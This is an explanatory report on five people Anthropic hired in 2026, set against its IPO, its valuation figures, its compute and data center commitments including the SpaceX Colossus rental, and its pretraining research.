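# Anthropic's 2026 hires from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Stack Infrastructure before its stock market listing

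## The July 2026 report and the company the five people joined

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of AI models and sells access to them. It is about five years old, and two of its seven co-founders, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, run it as chief executive and president. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that people benefit from it over the long term. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Cameron (2026)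 in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Stan (2026), citing the company's prospectus in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*, reported revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion for all of 2025, and a loss of $104 billion over the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than twelve times the figure for a year earlier.

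### CRN's list

CRN, a trade publication for firms that resell and install other companies' technology, published *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* on 7 July 2026. The article presented the five as some of the year's most significant hires and gave a short career history for each.

| Person | Last employer | Last post | Joined Anthropic | Post at Anthropic |
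| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andrej Karpathy | Tesla, in CRN's listing; he also founded Eureka Labs, an AI education start-up | Senior director of AI (Tesla) | May 2026 | No title announced by July; works on pretraining |
| Eric Boyd | Microsoft | President of AI platform | About April 2026 | Head of infrastructure |
| Tim Hughes | Stack Infrastructure | Chief development officer | February 2026 | Head of energy, leasing and land |
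| Ross Nordeen | xAI | Co-founder | May 2026 | Technical staff |
| Joe Mellet | Google Cloud | Head of customer engineering, startup acquisition | April 2026 | Head of applied AI, Americas startups |

The month given for Boyd's move is an inference from a June LinkedIn post, quoted by CRN, in which he wrote that he had been using Fable 5, an Anthropic model, "for the past 2 months". CRN gives no date for the move.

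CRN calls all five "top executives". The term fits Boyd and Hughes, who both went straight from one senior post to another. Boyd had spent 17 years at Microsoft and oversaw more than 1,500 people in Azure, its cloud computing business. Hughes was chief development officer at Stack Infrastructure, which builds data centers for large technology companies.

For Karpathy, the "From OpenAI" in CRN's headline refers to an earlier job, not the one he left to join Anthropic. He was a founding member of OpenAI and a research scientist there, but he left long before 2026. He then led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot and later started Eureka Labs. CRN's introduction similarly describes Hughes as Meta's former data center construction leader. He spent more than eight years at Meta, but he had been at Stack since 2019.

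Nordeen co-founded xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023. He joined Anthropic as a "member of technical staff", a title that AI labs give to engineers and researchers of any seniority. CRN writes that he "oversees" Anthropic's computing power, which the company uses to train its models and run them for customers. His own announcement, however, said he had come to "focus on compute". He may well direct other people, but neither his title nor his announcement shows that he does.

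Mellet ran a team of a few dozen sales engineers at Google Cloud, far smaller than Boyd's team of 1,500. ("Startup acquisition" in his old title means winning young companies as customers, not buying them.) CRN's list is better described as two executives, two well-known technical people and the head of a regional customer team.

CRN probably listed a customer engineering manager alongside Karpathy largely because of its readership. Many of its readers make their living selling Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, so they deal every week with the companies Boyd and Mellet came from. Before it names the five, the article describes Anthropic's program for resellers and consultancies, which includes a $100 million investment in a partner network, a certification scheme launched in March, and more than 100 partners, among them Accenture and Cognizant. The only outside commentator in the article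 is Val Henderson, chief executive of the consultancy Caylent, who took the hires as a sign of heavy investment in talent. Caylent had just opened a business unit devoted to Anthropic's products, so she was not a neutral judge. None of this makes the article's facts wrong, but the five are a trade editor's selection from a company of thousands and a poor sample of whom Anthropic hired in 2026.

### From a confidential draft to the first day of trading

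CRN linked the hiring to "an impending IPO this year". An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Before then, founders, employees and private investors hold the shares and have no public market in which to sell them.

A US company that wants to list must first register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, by filing a document called an S-1. The S-1 describes the company's business, its accounts, the risks it faces and who controls it. SEC staff review the document and send questions, and the company files amended versions until the staff are satisfied. The review covers only disclosure, and the SEC takes no view on whether the shares are a good investment. Anthropic printed the standard notice saying this on the front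 of its filing.

A company can submit its first draft confidentially, which lets it answer the regulator's questions before competitors and journalists see its accounts. Anthropic did this on 1 June 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the submission gave it the option to go public once the SEC had finished its review, and that it had not set a price or a number of shares. Four days before the submission, it had announced a private funding round of $65 billion that valued the company at $965 billion, which is evidently the source of CRN's "nearly $1 trillion". On the day of the submission, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO amid rapid growth* (2026) predicted that the listing would value the company even higher.

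All five people had joined by then, so the hires did come before the IPO, Hughes's by about nine months. A company needs months to prepare a draft S-1, so Anthropic was very likely working on one while it was recruiting some of them. But CRN mentioned the listing and the hiring in the same sentence without offering evidence that the listing was the reason for the hiring.

The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October, more than three months after CRN's article. According to *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?* (2026), by the forecasting service FutureSearch, the rules barred Anthropic from beginning its roadshow, the series of presentations to investors, until 10 November because it had used the confidential route. Its accounts to the end of June would also be too old to use from 12 November, so it had to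 add third-quarter figures before it could set a price. FutureSearch concluded that 18 or 19 November was the earliest realistic date for pricing.

On 10 November Anthropic published a price range of $70 to $78 a share and planned to offer 825 million shares. It kept both figures in the amended S-1 of 17 November. During a roadshow, the underwriters, the banks that buy the new shares and resell them, collect orders from investors and learn how much they will pay. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that strong demand had pushed the price well beyond expectations. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and increased the offer to 980 million shares.

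Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day, 19 November, under the symbol ANT. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that the rise was roughly in line with the average US listing and showed more about the banks' skill than about demand for AI.

### How much the sale raised

Reports give two totals for the proceeds, $81.3 billion and $93.5 billion, and both are correct. The smaller is for 980 million shares at $83. Telecompaper's *Anthropic prices 980 million IPO shares at USD 83* gives it as $81.34 billion. That is about a third more than the original 825 million shares would have raised at the middle of the planned range. Even the smaller total made this the largest IPO on record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June.

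The larger total includes the underwriters' extra allotment. In most large listings, the company gives the banks a 30-day option to buy up to 15% more shares at the offer price. The banks sell these extra shares to investors at the outset, before they own them. If the market price then falls below the offer price, the banks can buy the missing shares on the exchange, which helps steady the price. If it rises, they use the option and buy the shares from the company instead. Anthropic's banks had an option on 147 million shares and had used all of it by 20 November. That brought the offering to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The remaining $2 billion or so went to existing stockholders who sold some of their shares.

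Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately, at the same $83, to seven companies that supply it with chips or computing services. The seven included Google and Microsoft, from which it had hired people on CRN's list. Google put in $10 billion and Microsoft $1 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, an analysis of the final prospectus by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). The private sale brought the total to about $119.5 billion.

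### Why reports of the company's value differ

When Anthropic published its price range on 10 November, headlines that day put its market value between $968 billion and $1.405 trillion. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traced the spread to different share counts, which the headlines left out.

The narrow count includes only shares outstanding, which already exist and have an owner. There were 13.22 billion after the offering and the private sale, but before the extra allotment. The fully diluted count adds shares that Anthropic has promised or may have to issue later. These are mostly employees' stock options and share units, together with convertible notes held by Amazon, shares held back from acquisitions and shares due under a program that matches staff donations. Cape Fear Advisors added up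 the prospectus's table and got 18.14 billion, 37% more than the narrow count. That total counts options by the treasury method, which assumes that the company uses the money employees pay to exercise their options to buy back shares at the market price, and counts only the shares left over. An option with a very low exercise price therefore counts as almost a whole share.

Multiplying the two counts by the price at four moments gives these values:

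| Share price | Shares outstanding (13.22 billion) | Fully diluted (18.14 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $83, the offer price | $1.10 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| $111.50, first trade on 19 November | $1.47 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| $97.17, first close on 19 November | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| $121.04, close on 3 December | $1.60 trillion | $2.20 trillion |

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) uses the fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion in its headline. Reports that switch between the fully diluted share count and the narrower one can confuse readers. The share price fell about 13% between the first trade and the close, but Cameron wrote that the company's value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day and had cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close, which implies a fall of more than a third. The $2 trillion figure fits the fully diluted count,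 while the $1.27 trillion figure fits the narrower one.

Shares outstanding is the usual basis for comparing listed companies. The fully diluted figure is probably fairer for a comparison with May's $965 billion valuation, since investors in private rounds normally value a company on that basis. If they did so here, Anthropic's value rose by rather more than half between late May, when the last of the five had just arrived, and the night of the pricing.

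### The share price in early December

In the week after the listing, Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85, well under the offer price, before recovering to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On Thursday 3 December they rose another 8% to close at $121.04, according to AiSeek's later summary, *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). That evening the exchange announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed there, on 21 December. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) attributed the quick entry to the same rules that had helped SpaceX earlier in the year. Funds that track the index will then have to buy the shares.

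Anthropic's shares reached a new high of $124.17 at the start of trading on Friday 4 December, then lost the gain within minutes. By 9:47 a.m. in New York the price was $114.44, down 5.45% from Thursday's close, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). AI shares fell widely that day after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, and the Nasdaq Composite index lost 2.37%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). At $114.44, Anthropic's shares were still 38% above their offer price of two and a half weeks earlier.

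## Obtaining computing power: Eric Boyd, Tim Hughes and Ross Nordeen

Three of the five people on CRN's list work on computing power, Anthropic's largest operating expense. It cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and $9.9 billion in the third (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Anthropic rents almost all of it, and each of the three came from the kind of company it rents from. Boyd worked for a cloud provider and Hughes for a data center landlord. Nordeen helped found xAI, whose supercomputer Anthropic agreed to rent the same week he announced his move.

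### Three careers on the supply side

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Poaches Microsoft Executive to Lead Infrastructure* (2026) reported that Boyd announced his new job on LinkedIn on 7 April. He joined Microsoft in 2009 to manage development of Bing's advertising system. According to CRN, he became president of AI platform in 2015 and began leading the Azure AI team in 2018. His organization ran the machines on which Azure customers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Anthropic relied on his systems before it hired him.

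As head of infrastructure, Boyd builds and expands the systems that Anthropic's researchers and products rely on. Rahul Patil, the chief technology officer, wrote that Boyd's experience would help the company "meet record demand from customers", according to Fierce Network's *Anthropic snags Microsoft exec as new infrastructure chief*. Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had just passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

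Hughes held senior data center posts at Meta, which builds large data centers for its own use, before he moved to Stack Infrastructure, which builds them for other companies. A developer like Stack finds a site, secures electricity, puts up a building with cooling and backup power, and leases it to a large technology company, which usually installs its own computers. The developer earns rent over many years and borrows against the signed lease to pay for construction. Hughes, Anthropic's head of energy, leasing and land, has negotiated leases for the company as a tenant since February, and he knows the landlord's side from his work at Stack.

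Nordeen built supercomputing capacity at Tesla before he co-founded xAI. His work at Tesla ranged from chips and data centers to Kubernetes, a widely used program that spreads software across many machines. His announcement that he would "focus on compute" does not support CRN's word "oversees". But his title at Anthropic, member of technical staff, does not rule out wide authority, because he had the same title at xAI, where he reported directly to Elon Musk and Business Insider called him Musk's "right-hand operator", according to IQ.wiki's *Ross Nordeen*. Still, Anthropic already had a head of infrastructure when he arrived, and CRN offers no evidence that Nordeen, rather than Boyd or Patil, is in charge. It is safer to describe him as a senior specialist who works on compute.

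### From an empty site to a working data center

A large AI data center draws several hundred megawatts, as much as a small city, so developers choose sites mainly for access to electricity, near high-voltage lines or gas pipelines. They also need fiber-optic connections and a local government willing to approve the project. Zoning disputes, environmental permits and objections from neighbors can delay it. Hughes is responsible for this step, but partner companies do much of the work. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, they secure the land, power and buildings and then manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the capacity. In June, the Irish Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relayed a report that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for data centers in the United States, with a combined capacity of over one gigawatt, and had discussed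 financial backing from Google to help secure the leases.

Hughes is also responsible for the next step, the power contract. The developer applies to the local utility, whose engineers study whether existing lines and substations can carry the extra load and what would have to be added. In busy regions a large connection can take years, partly because transformers and other heavy equipment have long waiting lists. Some developers avoid the wait by generating electricity on site, and some of Anthropic's planned facilities will have their own gas-fired plants.

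Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, found power and facility contracts in Anthropic's S-1 that last 20 years and become more expensive each year. Anthropic also pays for fuel, with no cap. These terms make sense for the developer, since nobody will lend money for a gas plant without a customer who is bound to pay for decades. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one landlord's power purchases and publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause.

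Global Data Center Hub concludes that power is the tightest constraint on Anthropic's expansion, because a 20-year power contract will outlast several generations of chips. The contract's length makes power Anthropic's longest-lasting risk, but it does not establish that power delays projects more than a shortage of chips or credit does.

The third step is to secure a building, and Anthropic mostly leases. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment. At the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. Construction firms and developers do the physical work, and the S-1 names one of them, Fluidstack. The first Anthropic Direct facility opened in 2026.

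Even after Anthropic has signed, a project can stall if the developer cannot borrow the money to build it. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either carry a right to terminate or depend on conditions such as the other company obtaining financing, facilities or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of its agreement with Lambda, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its own facility. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. He has an interest in that view because he rents out competing capacity, but Anthropic added a warning about its partners' financing to the amended S-1 a week later. Hughes's team can choose landlords with better credit but has no control over the debt market.

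Anthropic deliberately reserves the building first and commits to the far more expensive chips once it has a clearer idea of what it needs. It can wait because it runs its models on four families of chips: Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. It still has to arrange compute 12 to 18 months in advance, and chipmakers may not have enough to sell.

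Much of this hardware is also leased through complicated financing. In June, *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a company set up for the purpose buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google make the TPUs, has separately agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward its chip rent. The loan carries 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If the interest compounds once a year, each $1 billion borrowed grows to $1.54 billion after five years.

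When the chips arrive, technicians mount them in racks, connect them to power and cooling, and link them with a very fast network. A large training run splits one calculation across thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results, so a few faulty cables or processors can slow all the others. Engineers test the system and replace faulty parts before anyone uses it. This work is closest to what Nordeen did at Tesla. Boyd, as head of infrastructure, is presumably responsible for the result, though neither his published job description nor Nordeen's mentions buying chips.

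The last step is software, which is clearly Boyd's responsibility because his job covers infrastructure for both research and products. Anthropic has written a program that decides which jobs run on which chips and at which provider. Training runs occupy large blocks of connected machines for weeks, whereas customers' requests arrive unpredictably and need answers within seconds. The program has to keep enough machines free for busy hours without leaving them idle the rest of the time. Engineers also have to adapt each model to each family of chips, which can delay the use of new hardware even after it is running.

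Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of that total. Kahn's figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, is larger than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs.

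### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In its amended S-1 of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half, $447.5 billion, is due by 2030 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that set no fixed amount.

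Earlier reports gave much smaller numbers because the first public S-1 left the overall total blank, and journalists added up different parts of it. Forlini's total was $542 billion to $567 billion, and Kahn's was as much as $750 billion. Forlini also wrote that Anthropic had signed a $417 billion compute deal on 31 December 2025. That is almost certainly a misreading, because Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not started on that date, according to Global Data Center Hub's reading of the same document.

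The payments due soonest are easier to judge than the total. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that rate. If sales stopped growing, the payments would slightly exceed its revenue. This comparison shows how much Anthropic is relying on growth, but it does not imply a shortfall, because sales were still growing by 47% a quarter.

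Kahn worries that the company's customers have made no comparable promise. Many of Anthropic's own contracts are "take-or-pay", so it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave at short notice. Anthropic has begun offering discounts to customers who agree to minimum spending over several years, but in June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. The conditional agreements reduce the risk a little, because some of that $213.8 billion may never fall due. However, they would lapse because a supplier had failed to deliver, which would hardly help Anthropic if demand were still strong.

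Anthropic Direct is partly a way to reduce Anthropic's dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it with compute, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that these companies might put their own needs first in a shortage, and might learn about its plans from its orders. Leasing buildings and chips more directly also means that Anthropic needs people who can do what the cloud companies used to do for it. That need is a more specific explanation for hiring Hughes and Boyd than the approaching stock market listing.

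### The rental of Colossus

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI had built. xAI was by then part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Anthropic said the site had more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. It did not give the agreement's price, length or termination terms.

The terms of Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX came out two weeks later because SpaceX was preparing its own listing. According to the passage from SpaceX's S-1 quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came into service. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The widely reported monthly price was therefore correct, but many reports misstated what it covered. Smalera, for instance, described it as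 the price of Colossus 1 alone, but SpaceX's filing covers capacity at both Colossus and a second site, Colossus II.

SpaceX put the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs in its final prospectus of 12 June, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic paid about $3,850 a month per GPU, or $5.27 an hour. The original announcement's figure of 220,000 GPUs would make the price $7.78 an hour, nearly 50% more.

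The total in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is the monthly fee multiplied over three years. But under the June terms, either company could give notice after the first three months and end the deal by early November 2026. Anthropic was bound to pay for only about six months, two of them at the reduced fee, or between $5 billion and $7.5 billion. Musk called the deal a 180-day lease and wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's."

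SpaceX relied on the same clause when the SEC asked why it had not published the agreements. It answered that it did not substantially depend on them, partly because either side could leave and partly because capacity was scarce and it could easily find other customers. This left Anthropic less secure, and its supplier was also training a competing model, Grok. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

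The companies then enlarged the deal, and by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX over terms running into 2029. Anthropic expected SpaceX to finish delivering the capacity in December, when the monthly payment would reach about $3.1 billion, almost two and a half times the price in the June prospectus. Neither side can give notice on the first agreement until January 2027, or on the second until March. After those dates, either side can still leave with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could reclaim the first part of the capacity by early April.

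SpaceX's accounts show the increase under way. A customer it calls only "Customer B" supplied about $5.03 billion of its third-quarter revenue, or $1.68 billion a month, and Bloomberg reported on 29 October that this customer was Anthropic. Anthropic said it had bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the same quarter but did not name the seller. The two amounts nearly match, which fits Bloomberg's report, but neither company has confirmed it in its filings.

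Nordeen announced his move on the same day as the original deal, according to The VC Corner's *Anthropic Just Hired a Nobel Laureate, an OpenAI Co-Founder*. He wrote that he had spent the previous weeks getting to know Anthropic's team. The shared date is not evidence that his hiring was part of the deal. He brought close knowledge of how xAI had assembled so much capacity so quickly.

### Why a short rental costs more

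The cost of that flexibility appeared in the third quarter, when Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The company blamed this mainly on short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic has not said how much more. If the $5.0 billion of short-term compute would have cost $4.43 billion under long contracts, a premium of about 13%, the extra cost would equal the whole loss.

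A second cause was the quarter's $2.0 billion of charges for the program that matches staff donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even with the expensive compute. The company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes both the donation charges and share-based pay, is better evidence of the damage from compute costs. It fell from 19% to 15%, and Anthropic attributed most of that fall to short-term compute.

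A hypothetical example shows why a company might accept the higher price anyway. Suppose it can rent a block of machines for $100 million a month and leave with three months' notice, or lease an identical block for five years, paying $70 million a month whether it uses the machines or not. Assume that it cannot sublet them, that any fall in demand comes without warning, and that interest and the aging of the chips make no difference.

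| How long the company needs the machines | Cost of renting | Cost of leasing | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | $2.7 billion | $4.2 billion | Renting, by $1.5 billion |
| 39 months | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion | Neither |
| All 60 months | $6.0 billion | $4.2 billion | Leasing, by $1.8 billion |

The first two rental figures include the three months of notice. In the last row, the company knows when the need will end and gives notice in time. The break-even point is the length of the lease multiplied by the ratio of the lease price to the rental price, minus the notice period: 60 × 0.7 − 3 = 39 months. It depends heavily on how much more the rental costs. If the lease were only 10% cheaper than the rental, the break-even point would be 51 months. If the lease were half the price, it would be 27 months.

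In practice, the leased machines in this example might take 18 months to arrive instead of being available today. Kahn reports that Anthropic earns a little over two dollars for every dollar it spends on compute. At roughly that rate, the block would bring in $140 million a month, twice its price on the long lease. A company that rents the block for those 18 months would take in $2.52 billion, pay $1.8 billion and have $720 million left before other costs, while one that waits for the lease would earn nothing from the block. Renting first and leasing later is therefore reasonable even at a price 43% higher. Anthropic says it is doing something similar, with plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its dedicated facilities open.

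If SpaceX ends the rental with three months' notice and replacing the machines takes 12 to 18 months, Anthropic would be without them for 9 to 15 months and lose between $1.3 billion and $2.1 billion of revenue. Every month sooner that Hughes can get a leased building ready shortens the time Anthropic depends on SpaceX.

### Deals that came before the hires

Several of the largest agreements date from before these three people could have had much effect on them.

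| Date | Agreement | Which of the three had joined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Plan to spend $50 billion on US data centers, starting in Texas and New York | None |
| Early April 2026 | Expanded deal with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 | Hughes |
| April 2026 | More than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon's cloud business, for up to 5 gigawatts | Hughes; Boyd arrived the same month |
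| 6 May 2026 | First rental of Colossus capacity from SpaceX | Hughes and Boyd; Nordeen announced his move that day |

Inter Capital is the source for the Google deal's capacity. According to Fierce Network, the deal was announced shortly before Boyd's appointment, so he cannot take credit for it. He had at most a few weeks to influence the Amazon deal, and such deals normally take months to negotiate. Hughes was at Anthropic for both deals, but he works on land, leases and energy, and both contracts were for chips and cloud services.

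The leases are a better place to look for his influence. Anthropic's total for leases signed but not yet started grew from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and he was there for most of that time. But the total includes leases on chips as well as buildings, and Anthropic had adopted the strategy before he came. After June it signed or amended agreements that added about $245 billion. All three had joined by then and any of them may have contributed, but the published accounts do not identify who negotiated these contracts.

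### Later infrastructure hires

Anthropic kept recruiting for the same work after Nordeen. Clive Chan, a hardware engineer, came from OpenAI in June. Tom Blomfield, a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator, also joined the compute team, although The VC Corner noted that he had no background in infrastructure. Amir Salek, who had spent years on Google's chips, joined in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). Udinmwen's *Google's head of data center design has jumped ship to Anthropic* (2026) reported that John M. Wilson, who held that post at Google, followed in October.

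Chan, Salek and Wilson have more specialized backgrounds than Boyd or Hughes. Two know chip design, and the third knows how to design the buildings that house the chips. A company that only rented finished capacity from a cloud provider would have little use for either skill, so their recruitment fits the move toward Anthropic Direct. They were hired too late to explain the capacity Anthropic was using in the autumn of 2026. With a lead time of 12 to 18 months, anything Wilson helped to order in October 2026 would start operating in late 2027 at the earliest.

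## Training the next models: Andrej Karpathy and researchers from Google

Research uses most of the computing power that Boyd, Hughes and Nordeen work to obtain. Andrej Karpathy, the best-known person on CRN's list, joined Anthropic to speed up research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Within six weeks of his announcement, three researchers from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were also moving to Anthropic, though CRN's list includes none of them.

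### How a lab pretrains a model

Pretraining starts with data. Researchers gather web pages, books, computer code and other text, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to use. They also set aside some text for testing, which the model must never see during training.

Next they design the model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model estimates how likely each token is to come next. The training program compares the estimate with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly. The designers choose how many parameters the network has, how they connect and how big each adjustment is.

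The usual measure of success is the loss, the average penalty for poor predictions. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, so a probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 and one of 10% gives 2.30. Perplexity expresses the loss on a different scale, where a value of 2 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

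Testing every idea with a full-size training run is too expensive, so researchers first train small models. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't fall below a certain minimum. The amount above that minimum tends to shrink by a steady percentage each time compute grows tenfold. Researchers fit a curve to the results of the small runs and extend it to predict the result of a large one.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how a better method saves compute. Compute is given in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. The loss above the floor falls by 20% with each tenfold increase in compute, and the new method lowers it by a further 20% at every size.

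| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss above the floor, old method | Loss above the floor, new method | Type of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | 1.00 | 0.80 | Measured in a trial run |
| 10²² | 0.80 | 0.64 | Measured in a trial run |
| 10²³ | 0.64 | 0.51 | Measured in a trial run |
| 10²⁴ | 0.51 | 0.41 | Predicted |
| 10²⁵ | 0.41 | 0.33 | Predicted |
| 10²⁶ | 0.33 | 0.26 | Predicted |

The new method needs 10²⁵ operations to reach the loss that the old one reaches with 10²⁶, a tenth of the compute. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $5.27 an hour, the rate implied by SpaceX's June prospectus, the old method's run would cost about $366 million and the new method's about $37 million. All six trial runs would cost less than $1 million in total. Even a method that lowered the loss above the floor by 6.5% would halve the compute needed.

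The prediction can be badly wrong, because some methods work much better at one size than at another. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with made-up figures for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. In the example, the design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A lab that tested it only at the small size might well discard it. Labs therefore try promising methods at several sizes before committing to a large run.

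At the speed assumed above, a large run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 100,000 chips for 29 days. Engineers compare the loss with the predicted curve and save copies of the model so they can restart after a hardware failure. If the loss jumps or drifts from the curve, they have to decide quickly whether to go back to an earlier copy.

The finished model then enters a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training program rewards good results. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that a model learns in this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant.

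### Karpathy's career and his task at Anthropic

Karpathy announced his move on 19 May 2026 and was due to start that week. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, Anthropic said he would join the pretraining team and help launch a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. Karpathy wrote that the next few years of work on large language models would be "especially formative" and that he was excited to "get back to R&D". He added that he still cared deeply about education and planned to return to it "in time".

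Karpathy first left OpenAI in 2017, when Musk recruited him to Tesla, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic just made one of the biggest hires in AI*. He left Tesla in 2022, went back to OpenAI for a year, and left again in 2024 to found Eureka Labs. He teaches a popular YouTube course on building neural networks from scratch and coined the term "vibe coding" for writing software by telling an AI model what the program should do.

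The Miami Herald credits Karpathy with practical knowledge of very large training runs from both OpenAI and Tesla. This is only partly fair, because his Tesla team trained vision systems for cars, a rather different problem from predicting text, and since 2022 he has been best known as a teacher. His experience as a user may be just as relevant to the new job. He had been testing the strongest AI models so intensively since December that he said he was in a "state of AI psychosis".

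Karpathy joined the existing pretraining team and works under Nick Joseph, who was already leading it. Reports differ slightly on Karpathy's authority over the new group. Axios wrote that he would "help launch" it, while the Miami Herald described him as leading it.

### Using Claude to do pretraining research

Neither announcement described how the group would work, but research of this kind usually follows a cycle. A researcher sets a goal, such as a lower loss for the same compute, and a compute limit. The AI model reads earlier results, proposes a change to the data or the design, writes the code and starts a small training run. It then reads the results, fixes errors and suggests what to try next. Many copies can do this at once. People decide which ideas deserve a larger test, check the code and the measurements, and approve anything that goes into the large training run.

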